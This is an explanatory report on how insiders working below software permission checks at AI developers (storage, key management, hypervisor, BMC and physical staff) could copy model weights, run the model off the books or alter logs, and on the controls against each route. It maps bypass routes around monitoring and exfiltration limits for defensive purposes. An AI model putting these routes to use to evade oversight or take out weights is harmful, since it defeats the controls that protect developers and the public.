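# Hypervisor, firmware, console and physical access beneath software access controls at AI developers

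## The layers beneath a permission check, and who works on them

Companies that develop frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run their most capable systems on large clusters of servers and control in software which employees may use them. Their most closely guarded asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The companies restrict and monitor staff access to the weights through permissions, approval rules and query logs. These are application-level controls, because the software that staff normally use to access a model enforces them.

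That software runs on machines that other people maintain. An infrastructure-level insider is someone with legitimate access to the hardware, firmware, host system or storage, whether they work for the developer, a cloud provider or a contractor. Such a person may be able to copy or run a model without going through the permission check, depending on which layer they work on and what protects it.

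### One query, from login to weights

OpenAI and Google have published enough to follow a request through most of the layers. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the clusters where it trains its models, and Google publishes an overview of its whole infrastructure, last updated in June 2024. Neither company traces an employee's query to an unreleased model from end to end, but the two accounts complement each other, and ordinary data-center practice fills the gaps between them.

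An engineer who wants to question a model that her company has not released first logs in. At OpenAI in 2024, a Microsoft service called Entra ID verified users' identities and monitored for unusual logins. Google's equivalent issues a short-lived ticket that travels with each request and identifies the user behind it.

The software then checks whether her role covers this model. OpenAI built a tool called AccessManager that sends requests for sensitive access to designated approvers. Access to storage that holds weights needs more than one approval and expires after a set period unless someone renews it. Under Google's two-person rule, an engineer cannot carry out a sensitive operation until a second authorized engineer agrees. At some point in this sequence, the software also records the query in a log. On Google Cloud, for instance, a request passes through permission rules, audit logs,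 quotas and billing before any machine behind these layers starts work on it.

All of that is the application layer. The orchestration software beneath it assigns jobs to machines (OpenAI uses Kubernetes, and Google uses its own system, Borg). Copies of a chat model run around the clock, so the orchestrator has usually placed them on machines before the engineer's question arrives and goes to a free copy. The orchestrator also keeps the organization's list of running jobs. An off-books job is a computation that uses the organization's hardware but is missing from its record of approved jobs.

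The copy of the model that answers her often runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical server into these virtual machines and controls their memory and devices. Some clusters have no hypervisor and run jobs directly on the host system, the operating system of the physical server. In both cases, accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) do the arithmetic.

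When the model's service started, perhaps weeks before the engineer's query, it used its own identity and permission to read the weight files from storage and load them into the accelerators' memory. Her query uses the weights already in memory and doesn't open the files, so she can use the model without any right to read its weights. The service has that right all the time.

Google describes a similar problem with Gmail, which by default could request any user's contacts at any moment. Google's remedy is a ticket that names a user, and the contacts service releases only that user's data. This works because each user has different contacts. A model's weights are the same for every user, so a ticket cannot reduce what the model's service has to hold, and anyone who controls the machine that service runs on is close to having the weights too.

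### Below the operating system

Every server also contains firmware, the low-level software that starts or controls a component and is stored in it. Some of it runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that administrators use to control the machine remotely. The US National Security Agency explained in a press release, NSA (2023), that a BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down. Neal Ziring, the agency's technical director for cybersecurity, added that an attacker who controls the BMC's firmware can operate a critical server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. The BMC also provides console access, as iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware* noted. Console access lets someone control a server as if they were sitting at its screen and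 keyboard.

The layer under the firmware is the hardware, including accelerators, boards, disks and cables. Some servers carry a chip that acts as a root of trust, a component whose keys and code every later check of the machine's state relies on. Google designs its own, called Titan. A server with such a chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. Google issues network credentials only to machines running the intended software and firmware. Many newer processors also offer confidential computing, hardware isolation meant to prevent the machine's own administrators from reading a running workload.

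Last come the building and its power. The whole stack, from the top down, looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it contains | Who usually has legitimate access |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Login, permission check, approval rules, query log | The developer's software and security engineers |
| Orchestration software | Scheduler, list of approved jobs | The developer's infrastructure staff; cloud engineers where the provider manages the cluster |
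| Storage and backups | Weight files, log files, spare copies of both | Storage administrators at the developer or the cloud provider |
| Hypervisor and host system | Virtual machines, server memory, device drivers | Cloud engineers; the developer's infrastructure staff on machines it runs itself |
| Firmware and BMC | Start-up code, remote console | Data-center operations staff; hardware vendors, who write the updates |
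| Hardware | Accelerators, boards, disks, root-of-trust chips | On-site technicians, vendors' engineers, repair contractors |
| Building and power | Doors, racks, cameras, electricity, cooling | Guards, electricians and technicians of the owner or the colocation operator |

In practice, the layers are a little less neatly stacked than this. Storage, for example, runs on its own servers, which have their own firmware and physical access. Weights can also be kept on laptops, which nearly every row of the table leaves out. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the strongest level of protection for AI data centers, said in a talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

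### Why a check binds only those who meet it

A permission check doesn't stop anyone who can get around it. In computer security, the part of a system that decides each request for access is called the reference monitor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it in its catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the control's wording, which specifies a mechanism that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". None of NIST's standard baselines includes the control, even the one for high-impact systems, so an organization can meet that baseline without it.

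The engineer's permission check doesn't fully meet those conditions. The software invokes it for every request that arrives through the application, but not when an administrator of the host system reads the server's memory or a storage administrator restores a backup to another disk. Other checks may cover those actions, and at a careful company they will, but each of those checks is a separate mechanism with separate administrators. The application's check also isn't tamperproof against these people, since it is a program on a machine that they maintain. Finally, a modern cluster runs far more code than anybody can analyze completely.

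A protection's trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers all of a computer system's protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software. A longer definition, quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Trusted computing*, adds that enforcement also depends on what administrators enter, such as a user's clearance. It makes sense to count the people themselves as part of the base, because if one administrator can switch off a log, the log's value depends on that administrator as well as on the code.

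The trusted computing base of a permission check is therefore much larger than the check itself. It normally includes the operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware, the BMC, the chips, and everyone who can change any of them. Security engineers try to shrink it, for example with confidential computing, which aims to remove the hypervisor and its administrators.

### Who the people are, and who employs them

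Google's definition of insider risk is broad enough to include people who work on the lower layers. It covers current and former employees, contractors and other business partners who have or had authorized access. Software engineers at such a company rarely touch these layers, and most Google employees never enter a data center (Wong, 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*). The people who work on the data-center floor are a different group, with different skills and often different employers, and few of them would have any reason to be on a model's access list.

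In Google's threat scenarios, the attacker may already have legitimate access to the data center floor. Google calls the zone between arm's length from a machine in a rack and the software running on it the "physical-to-logical space". The company points out that anyone on the floor of a conventional data center can plug a USB stick into an exposed port. Google removes or disables ports and encloses some racks, opening the enclosures only to staff with a time-limited business reason. It also has workloads wipe sensitive data when certain signals coincide, such as a rack-door alarm and a chassis-opening signal. Google concludes that an attacker who reaches a machine still cannot extract any data, but this is the company's assessment of its own design and applies only to its machines.

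Much of the AI industry runs on hardware that other companies own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get their computing power mainly by renting it from such companies, Epoch AI reports. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on hardware that their parent companies own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, though Meta also rents.

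Three arrangements follow from this, and they differ in who works on the layers beneath the software. With *owned* hardware, the developer or its parent buys the machines and can choose who administers every layer down to the chips. It may not own the building, though. In colocation, a company places its machines in another firm's data center, and that firm's technicians handle doors, power and sometimes repairs. Google does this with some servers, and adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the operator's security measures.

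With *leased* hardware, the developer has sole use of whole machines and often runs the host system, while the owner repairs the machines and frequently keeps control of the BMC. With *cloud-hosted* hardware, the provider runs the hypervisor, host system, firmware and building, and the developer's control starts at the virtual machine. Contracts can divide these roles differently, so the label alone is not enough to tell who can do what.

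The chain can also include more than two companies. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers, so a developer's job might run on layers maintained by staff at Microsoft, the smaller cloud company and a colocation firm. Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. In that case, the developer may lack operational control of the hardware, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out. Without that control, the developer cannot reassign or inspect the machines that hold the weights.

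### Three different harms

"Unauthorized access" covers at least three things that an infrastructure-level insider might do, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

The first is copying the weights, which gets the most attention. RAND's five security levels, for example, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in 2024, grade the protection of weights from SL1, enough against amateurs, to SL5, enough against the top operations of the most capable states. The developer cannot recall a copy. As Thiergart observed, whoever has it can remove the safety training, and the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. But the thief has to get the data out and needs accelerators to run the model. OpenAI's research environment lets network traffic leave only for destinations on an approved list, which makes a large transfer harder. Such a list doesn't stop someone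 from carrying out a disk, which is why Google tracks each drive through its life and shreds any that fails its cleaning procedure.

An insider who runs the model in place does not have to get anything past the controls on outgoing traffic or supply their own chips. They do need a way to start a job, or to send queries to a running model, without leaving a record under their name. The job still draws power and occupies accelerators that colleagues want. Telemetry reconciliation is meant to detect such jobs by comparing measured power and accelerator activity with the record of approved jobs.

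Someone can also alter the records rather than the model. A person with a valid permission could use a model for a forbidden purpose and then delete the log entries, or could add an approval that nobody gave. In one respect this is the worst of the three, because investigators who find a clean log cannot tell whether nothing happened or someone deleted the evidence. The usual protection is to send logs immediately to a separate system with separate administrators. This protects only events that were logged, and events can go unlogged without any tampering. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring of model behavior had not covered all training and inference runs that used tools, and that the company was still improving how it collects security logs.

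### A frontier model in a few hands

The familiar worry about model weights is theft by a foreign state, and a newer one is about people inside the company or the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, because AI systems could do work for which a coup has always needed many willing people. One route they describe is exclusive access, in which a few senior figures use capabilities that nobody else has. Their proposed remedies include rules on legitimate use, which depend on someone being able to find out who is running the model.

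*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system and gradually turn it to their own ends. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of how insiders and others might plant hidden loyalties in models, judges insider threats to be moderately likely but does not measure their rate. It adds that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as business need, and may influence reviews of that access.

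Executives who can order a permission check overridden don't need to bypass it through the hypervisor, which is a reason not to worry too much about hypervisors. But an override usually leaves traces, such as an approval, a log entry or a puzzled colleague. The lower layers matter to these executives mainly for secrecy, and the person who can provide it may be a fairly junior administrator. For someone without the authority to override anything, those layers may be the only way to get access.

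Scale is the main reason for doubt. One evening's questions to a model would be hard to spot in a large cluster's traffic, but months of heavy use across thousands of accelerators would delay other people's jobs and show up in the power readings. For now, we can only guess where a serious attempt to gain power would fall between those two, and therefore how much an off-books job could accomplish before somebody noticed.

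## What each layer can read, copy or run, and what it records

How far an infrastructure-level insider can get depends mostly on where the weights are unencrypted, who can start software on a machine, and who keeps the logs. Anyone who knows the systems' design can work this out without waiting for an incident. This method shows what a position permits, but not how often people abuse it. It also describes typical installations, and a particular developer may have closed some of the gaps below or opened others.

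### Storage and backups

Storage administrators create and resize volumes, replace failed drives and make sure backups work. This gives them control over the many copies that storage systems make. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a public draft from NIST, describes the usual kinds. Backups go periodically to a separate set of devices, some of them offline. Replicas go to a second site, immediately or after a delay. People make point-in-time copies for quick recovery or to clone live data for testing. A snapshot often holds only the changes since some base copy, so it may be useless without that copy, but an image backup holds everything on the device.

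If the storage system decrypts these copies when it serves them, its administrator can in principle read and copy the weights. If the files were already encrypted when they arrived and somebody else holds the key, the administrator can copy only encrypted data.

Storage administrators can't normally start a job, because the accelerators are in machines run by other administrators. They could change files that those machines load, so careful developers sign their software and check the signature before running it. Records are more exposed, because an administrator can alter or delete any log file on storage they control, including a model's query log if it is kept there.

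Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend logging changes to accounts, privileges and settings for all types of data, but logging data access only where the data is extremely sensitive. Under that approach, copying a weight file leaves a record only if someone has classified the file as extremely sensitive and turned on access logging. That is presumably an easy decision for the main copy of a frontier model, but it is easier to forget for last month's backup or a clone that a test team requested.

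People may overlook storage security. When it released the first version of this guide, NIST (2020) observed that storage had received less security attention than computing and networks. The 2026 draft repeats the remark almost word for word and adds that organizations don't always include storage systems in their programs for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In the draft's few lines on AI, NIST expects the same threats at greater scale and speed.

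### Encryption at rest, step by step

Encryption at rest means that the data is scrambled while it sits on a disk or tape. Its value against insiders depends on who holds the key and when they release it. Arrangements vary, but a common one for a file of weights works like this:

1. When a training run finishes, the software that saves the weights creates a data key, typically a random number of 256 bits, and encrypts the file with it.
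2. A key management system encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which never leaves that system. The encrypted data key goes into storage next to the file, and the software erases the readable one.
3. Weeks later, the model's service starts on a server. It proves its identity to the key management system and hands over the encrypted data key.
4. The key management system checks whether its rules allow this service to use the key. If they do, it logs the request and returns the readable data key.
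5. The service decrypts the weights as it loads them into the accelerators' memory. They stay there in plaintext, and nobody needs the key again until the next restart.

This stops a thief who has only the disk, a storage administrator who has only the encrypted file, and anyone who finds an old backup. It doesn't stop someone who can obtain the key. An administrator of the key management system may be able to change the rules in step 4 so that another service qualifies for the key, though they still need a copy of the encrypted file. It also doesn't stop whoever runs the server in step 5, because they control the machine from which the service proves its identity and can in principle read the decrypted data from memory without requesting the key.

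Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that data becomes plaintext whenever someone accesses it, and that storage encryption "should not be the primary confidentiality protection for sensitive data."

They also ask organizations to choose the point of encryption carefully, meaning where on its route the data is encrypted and decrypted. A self-encrypting drive protects against theft of the drive, but everyone who reads through the storage system gets plaintext. If the storage system does the encrypting, its administrators can still read the data. The storage staff lose that ability only when the software that saves the weights encrypts them first, as in the steps above. A company could truthfully call any of these "encryption at rest", so an outsider can learn little from the phrase alone about which insiders can read the weights.

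Anyone who already has an encrypted copy of a model needs only the key to make it usable. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, too small for any plausible restriction on outgoing data to catch. The draft therefore recommends limiting how long a key exists in readable form, preventing users from viewing it, and logging what happens to it from creation to deletion. It also recommends backing up keys, since losing a key means losing the data, and the backups need guarding too.

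The draft gives 256 TiB as an example of the most data that one key should protect, which is enough for more than 250 copies of a one-terabyte model. An organization that wants a leaked key to expose only one copy has to protect less data with each key than this limit allows.

The main controls on key administrators are a second person's approval for changes to the release rules and a log of key use that the administrators cannot edit. A key management system can also require an attestation before it releases a key, so that a machine with altered software doesn't get one. How much protection this adds depends on the firmware checks that the attestation relies on.

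### The host system and the hypervisor

Because of step 5, the people who administer the host system and the hypervisor are the hardest to exclude. Unless the machine uses confidential computing, the weights and prompts are in plaintext in the server's memory and on the connections between chips while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them: a sufficiently privileged hypervisor or host operating system, another customer on the same hardware, or someone with physical access. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the problem, and their paper measures how much the protection slows the system but doesn't test whether it works. Still, their description of the unprotected machine follows from how servers are built and isn't controversial.

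*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that exposure grows once a model goes into service. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas in service they are fixed and long-lived, often with copies in several places and on rented machines. The most widely used models are therefore likely to have the most copies in places where their developers have the least control.

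*CloakLM* is a program that scrambles the layout of the weights in accelerator memory, so that a raw capture of the memory is hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host operating system, hypervisor or firmware from their threat model, because such attackers can defeat any software-only defence of this kind, just as they can get around a permission check.

Host administrators can also start programs as part of their work. A program started directly on a host, or in a new virtual machine, may not appear on the orchestrator's list of jobs. To run a frontier model this way, an administrator still needs idle accelerators and a readable copy of the weights. The administrator needs neither to send questions to a copy that is already running. The service may log those questions, but without the employee's name that the application would have attached.

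Logging in to a host normally leaves a record, and so does creating, copying or moving a virtual machine. The NIST draft's minimum list of events to log includes restarts, privileged operations and the movement of virtual servers between physical ones. But a host handles the memory of its virtual machines all the time, and ordinary logs don't record each read. An investigator might find that an administrator had a session on the host but be unable to tell what they looked at. If the logs are still on the host, the administrator can edit them.

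The most practical control is to let few people log in to the hosts. Reviewed code can carry out routine changes, and a person who needs to log in can get a short session approved by a colleague. RAND (2024), which defined the five security levels, warned that requiring approval from several people does little if someone can bypass the standard tools and reach the files directly. It also recommended comparing the security software on each machine with a protected reference copy and treating a mismatch as a possible breach. Neither measure stops an approved administrator from reading memory during an approved session. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that, though it also has limits.

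### Console access and the management controller

A BMC gives remote control of a server but doesn't normally hold the weights, so someone trying to copy them would mainly use it to reach the host. Someone who opens a console through the BMC usually sees the same login prompt as a person standing at the machine, and needs an account on the host to get further.

Console access through the baseboard management controller (BMC) matters more for running software than for reading or copying data. An administrator with this access can restart a server and may be able to start it with software that the orchestrator has no record of. The restart ends any running service and normally clears the weights from memory, so the new software needs a key to load them again from storage. Whether it can do so depends on the firmware's start-up checks and the rules for releasing the key. If both work, the administrator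 controls a powerful computer but can't load the model. If both fail, BMC access gives the administrator as much as an account on the host would.

BMC administrators can often clear the controller's event log. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on logs that stay on a device, since people can tamper with them more easily and the small memory soon overwrites old entries. Other teams keep better evidence. When a server restarts unexpectedly, their records show that it dropped out of the orchestrator's list of healthy machines and that its service stopped responding. Somebody will probably ask what happened, but the question may not seem urgent in a cluster of many thousands of machines, where hardware fails every day.

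The draft's advice on managing storage devices applies fairly well to BMCs. It recommends putting management ports on their own isolated network, which administrators can reach only through a jump server, a gateway that checks who they are and can record the whole session. Each administrator should have a personal account, and the organization should replace default passwords. The draft also recommends logging the same events whether someone acts through the normal network or a separate management channel.

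Two exceptions weaken this. A technician using a keyboard and screen at the machine bypasses the jump server, so there is no session recording. The draft also lets organizations keep an emergency account not assigned to one person, which is sensible when the login system has failed, but they then need another way to establish who used it.

Equipment vendors often have a remote connection for support, too. The draft recommends switching it off if nobody uses it. Otherwise, it recommends that the customer approve each connection where possible, restrict it to known addresses and users, log it in full, and forbid software updates over it in sensitive settings. Without such rules, a vendor's support staff also have console-like access, and the AI developer may not know who they are.

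### Physical access

A technician's simplest option is to take a drive out of a machine. Technicians regularly replace failed drives, so carrying one looks ordinary. Drives are also exposed away from the rack. Chandramouli and Hibbard mention backup media on the way to an off-site store and equipment in transit during a data-center move, and they warn that unwiped drives waiting for disposal can together become a high-value target. Overwriting wipes magnetic disks but not flash drives, which don't write new data over the old. For flash drives, an organization can destroy the encryption key or the drive itself.

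If the weights on the drive are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, the thief can't read them. Data in a running machine is harder to steal but more valuable. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which an observer with access to the link between a server and its accelerator reconstructed a complete neural network from the traffic. That takes special equipment and skill that most repair technicians lack. The risk would be greater with a technician working for an intelligence service.

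Physical access alone doesn't let anyone start a job, because the console still requires a login. It also doesn't allow subtle changes to logs. A technician can remove or destroy the disk that holds a log, but this is conspicuous and doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The draft recommends keeping at least one off-site copy of every log, so that the record survives if a disk is lost.

The usual records of physical access are door logs, camera footage and repair tickets. A door log shows when someone entered a room but not what they did there. It is more useful when compared with other records, such as the storage system's alert that a drive has disappeared or an inventory of drives by serial number. For strong protection, RAND recommended that neither one person nor a pair should be able to reach the machines without further approval. This is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule, presumably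 to guard against two colleagues colluding. RAND also recommended banning phones and storage devices near the machines and removing or sealing unneeded ports.

### Logs that somebody else keeps

The usual protection against log tampering is to send entries immediately to a separately administered system. When an event occurs, the machine writes an entry and sends it over an encrypted connection to a log server. The server keeps the entry on write-once storage, which prevents changes and deletions for a set period. Once the entry is stored there, the first machine's administrator cannot retract it.

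An administrator can still tamper with log entries while they wait in a queue on the machine, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend sending entries as events occur, without buffering. An administrator can also switch the logging off, so the draft recommends checking continuously that every device is still sending entries, with high-priority alerts when one stops. It also recommends at least three synchronized time sources in different places. An investigator may have to match a door log with a console session and a file access, and if the clocks disagree by ten minutes, a technician may appear to have left before the file was accessed.

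RAND suggested a stronger version that uses a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Machines can send log entries through it, but nobody can send back a command to edit them. This is less convenient, because the log server cannot confirm over the same link that an entry arrived.

Keeping logs in a separate store does not ensure that they are true. Someone with full control of a host could make it send false entries, and write-once storage would preserve them. This is a good reason to compare logs from systems with different administrators. If the key management system logged the release of a model's key on Sunday night, but the orchestrator has no record of a service starting then, a host administrator cannot remove the discrepancy by editing the host.

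The people who administer the storage systems and the log servers also have to be separate. The draft recommends that storage systems use the organization's central login service instead of their own accounts, which is good advice for most purposes. But if the log servers use the same service, whoever administers it may be able to grant themselves roles on both systems, even if different teams run them.

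According to the draft, many organizations keep logs for compliance and rarely look at them, and attackers have sometimes controlled machines for months or years while the evidence sat in unread logs. I would count a log that nobody reads as evidence for a later investigation, not as a control.

### What a limit on output can do

The time needed to copy a model over a network is the size of the copy in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A limit on outgoing traffic makes copying take longer.

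A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10 Gbit/s connection, fairly ordinary in a data center, can transfer it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. If the connection is limited to 1 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days, and a thief has to avoid detection for that whole time.

These times are too comfortable for the defender, because a thief may not need the full copy. RAND advised developers to assume 4 bits per parameter when they set such limits, since models in that compressed form still perform decently. It added that even a part of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities in models built from many specialized components. The last column below uses one of RAND's own examples, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for researchers who run their own code on the weights. (RAND equates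 this with about 100 bits a second, but it works out at nearly 900.)

| Copy | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days | 285 years |
| Complete, 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 100 seconds | 12 days | 36 years |

The smallest copy takes less than two weeks to transfer at 1 Mbit/s. RAND recommended planning for a copy at least ten times smaller than the weights' actual size, which is about the reduction shown in the bottom row.

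Limits of this kind are workable because text is tiny compared with weights. Models write in tokens, fragments of words that take up roughly four bytes each. A 1 Mbit/s connection can carry about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for several hundred conversations at once. That would be ample for a model in internal testing, but a popular public product would need a much higher limit or many separate connections. Some research is also incompatible with these limits. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

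Individual allowances also add up. RAND suggested that each approved researcher might have a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One person with one account would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte. All 50 accounts together could take out 600 GB in a year, which is more than the complete 4-bit copy. It is easier to imagine one person controlling 50 accounts than 50 researchers colluding, so it is important to monitor the total across accounts.

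A bandwidth limit covers only the connections it is set on. Developers sometimes need to move weights quickly, for example to open a new data center or replicate storage at a second site, and those links cannot run at 1 Mbit/s. A network administrator may also be able to raise a limit enforced only in software, which is one argument for enforcing it in hardware.

It also does nothing against someone who doesn't use the network. Carrying a terabyte of data out of the building on a drive in ten minutes is equivalent to a transfer rate of more than 13 Gbit/s, and no network device detects it. Only encryption, searches and an inventory of drives help against this kind of theft.

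Using the model where it is also gets around the limit, because only its answers have to leave. A million tokens of text, enough to fill several long books, is about 4 megabytes and takes half a minute to send over a 1 Mbit/s connection. Someone working inside the data center doesn't need to send even the answers out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that address several of these routes together, with strict partitions between systems, one-way data links and restricted physical access. It says limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most frontier models will presumably keep running in data centers that have faster connections and allow more people inside.

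### The layers against the three harms

The table shows what each position permits in principle on machines with ordinary settings and no confidential computing. Key management has its own row because key administrators can undo the protection encryption gives against everyone else.

| Administrators of | Copying weights | Running the model off the books | Altering records | Usual trace | Main controls |
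|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and backups | Yes, unless the files arrive encrypted and others hold the key | No, except by changing files that other machines load | Yes, for logs on the same storage | Storage audit log, if it covers reads | Keys held elsewhere; write-once storage |
| Key management | Only with an encrypted copy from elsewhere | Not alone, but they can release a key to an unapproved service | Possibly, for the log of key use | Log of key use and rule changes | Second approver for rule changes; log held elsewhere |
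| Host and hypervisor | Yes, from memory while the model runs | Yes | Yes, for local logs, but not for entries already sent | Login and session; often nothing for memory reads | Few, approved sessions; confidential computing |
| Console and BMC | Mostly indirectly, through the host | Yes, if the server accepts other software and obtains the key | Yes, for the BMC's own log | Restart; session recording on the jump server | Isolated management network; firmware verification |
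| Building and hardware | Yes from unencrypted drives; from running machines only with special equipment | Not without a login | Can destroy local logs, but not remote copies | Door log, cameras, missing-drive alert | Encryption; drive inventory; supervised entry |

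## Checking firmware and management controllers

Several of the controls above assume that a server's firmware is genuine. If someone has altered it, a rule that releases a model's key only to approved machines may release it to a machine that only appears to be approved. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from NIST, ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that AI data centers face. A malicious change to firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. A server's firmware includes the main processor's start-up code and the code in the BMC, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators.

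### Signatures and measurements

A signature shows who approved a piece of firmware. The vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and signs it with a private key. Before installing an update, the server recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. But this protects only the update process, and someone who has opened the server may be able to change the firmware without going through that process.

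Secure boot checks signatures every time the server starts. Each program checks the next one's signature before handing over control, and does not run unsigned code.

Measured boot doesn't refuse anything. Each program computes the hash of the next one and passes it to a security chip, which adds it to a running record:

*new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)*

Software can extend this value but can't set it to a chosen number, so a malicious program that runs late in the start-up can't erase the record of what loaded before it. The final value depends on every program and the order in which they load. Another system that has the value an approved start-up produces can compare the final value with it.

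Servers benefit from having both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot may accept an old firmware version with a known flaw, because the vendor's signature on it is still valid. Measured boot records which version ran, but this only helps if another system checks the record and can deny the server something it needs.

Both chains start with the root of trust, a component that nothing earlier has checked. In Google's servers, the Titan chip sits between the memory that stores the start-up code and the parts that run it, including the BMC and the main processor, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. This position lets it check the code from the first instruction. Guo and Tomlinson describe a root of trust as immutable and "inherently trusted", so its users have to trust the company that designed it.

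### One boot after a repair

Suppose a technician has replaced the main board of an accelerator server, and the machine is about to rejoin a cluster that runs an unreleased model. Designs vary, but on a well-protected server the start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The technician reconnects the power. The BMC starts immediately, before the main processor, and the root of trust checks the signature on its firmware. This catches a BMC whose firmware somebody modified in the warehouse or the repair shop.
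2. The root of trust checks the UEFI, the code that prepares the hardware and finds an operating system. This catches altered start-up code that would have survived a reinstallation.
3. The UEFI checks the boot loader, which checks the host system or hypervisor. This catches an unsigned operating system, whether the technician brought it on a USB stick or a remote administrator selected it through the BMC.
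4. Meanwhile, the security chip has collected a measurement at each step. The measurements reveal software that is genuine but not what the organization intended, such as outdated firmware on the replacement board. They can also reveal that somebody has switched secure boot off.
5. The server asks to join the network. Google Cloud seals each machine's credentials to a policy that lists the allowed firmware and software versions, so a machine with the wrong measurements can't use them. The key management system can check the same measurements.

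Not every server does all of this. Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, had already introduced a hardware root of trust for the main start-up process when it described step 1 as an improvement it was working towards with newer BMC chips.

A server that passes every check can still be insecure. Its genuine firmware may contain an undiscovered flaw, and a host administrator can read the memory even after a clean boot. The measurements also cover only what the server loaded at its last boot, and somebody may have changed the BMC's firmware since then without restarting the host. The BMC therefore needs its own checks between restarts. Joint guidance from the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends monitoring its integrity, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NSA, CISA Issue Baseboard Management Controller Cybersecurity Guidance*.

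The five steps also don't necessarily cover the firmware in accelerators and network cards. NIST has separate guidelines, SP 800-193, on protecting firmware, detecting unauthorized changes and recovering from them. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware vendor AMI, says the guidelines apply to management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs, and call for detecting changed firmware before it runs. Recovery matters because a server that detects bad firmware but has no good copy to restore is out of service. In a cluster short of accelerators, somebody will then be tempted to skip the check.

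### Restricting access to the BMC

Cloudflare says it keeps its management network separate from other traffic, and staff can reach it only from within the same data center, through jump servers. The company changes the passwords on default accounts and also disables the accounts, and it limits which programs on a host can communicate with the BMC. It logs all BMC activity by default, including failed logins, console use, restarts and firmware changes.

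Such a log can show that an administrator opened a console at 2 a.m. and restarted the server. A session recording also shows what they did in the console. If five people share the account, neither record identifies which of them it was, so giving each administrator an individual account comes first.

CISA (2023) warned that organizations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs. Separation can also fail by accident. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explained that on many servers the host and the BMC share one physical network port, and a BMC that loses its settings can end up on whatever network that port is connected to. Organizations therefore can't assume that every BMC is still on the isolated network, and have to scan their other networks for any that aren't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards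 for AI* recommends vetting firmware suppliers and treating an AI data center's management network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that can control everything else.

After a repair, the operator should verify the firmware again, restore the intended settings and replace any BMC password that the technician knew. It's best to do this before the server gets a key or a job, because if the check runs a week later, the weights may have been exposed in the meantime.

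A server needs the same checks when its tenant changes. Some cloud providers rent out whole physical servers, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that this gives an attacker enough access to make attacks on start-up code feasible. Without a new check, the next customer could inherit the previous one's changes. Guo and Tomlinson also point out that data can remain in accelerator memory if nobody clears it properly between customers. A developer that leases servers often has to rely on the owner to do this work and share the results.

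### What security testing has found

NVIDIA's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package from AMI that is common in data centers. It found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The team also confirmed that control of the BMC could lead to control of the host. It reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could patch them and coordinate fixes with its other customers. Slides for the conference talk *Lights Out* (2026) date this work to 2023, so the results describe firmware that is now several years old.

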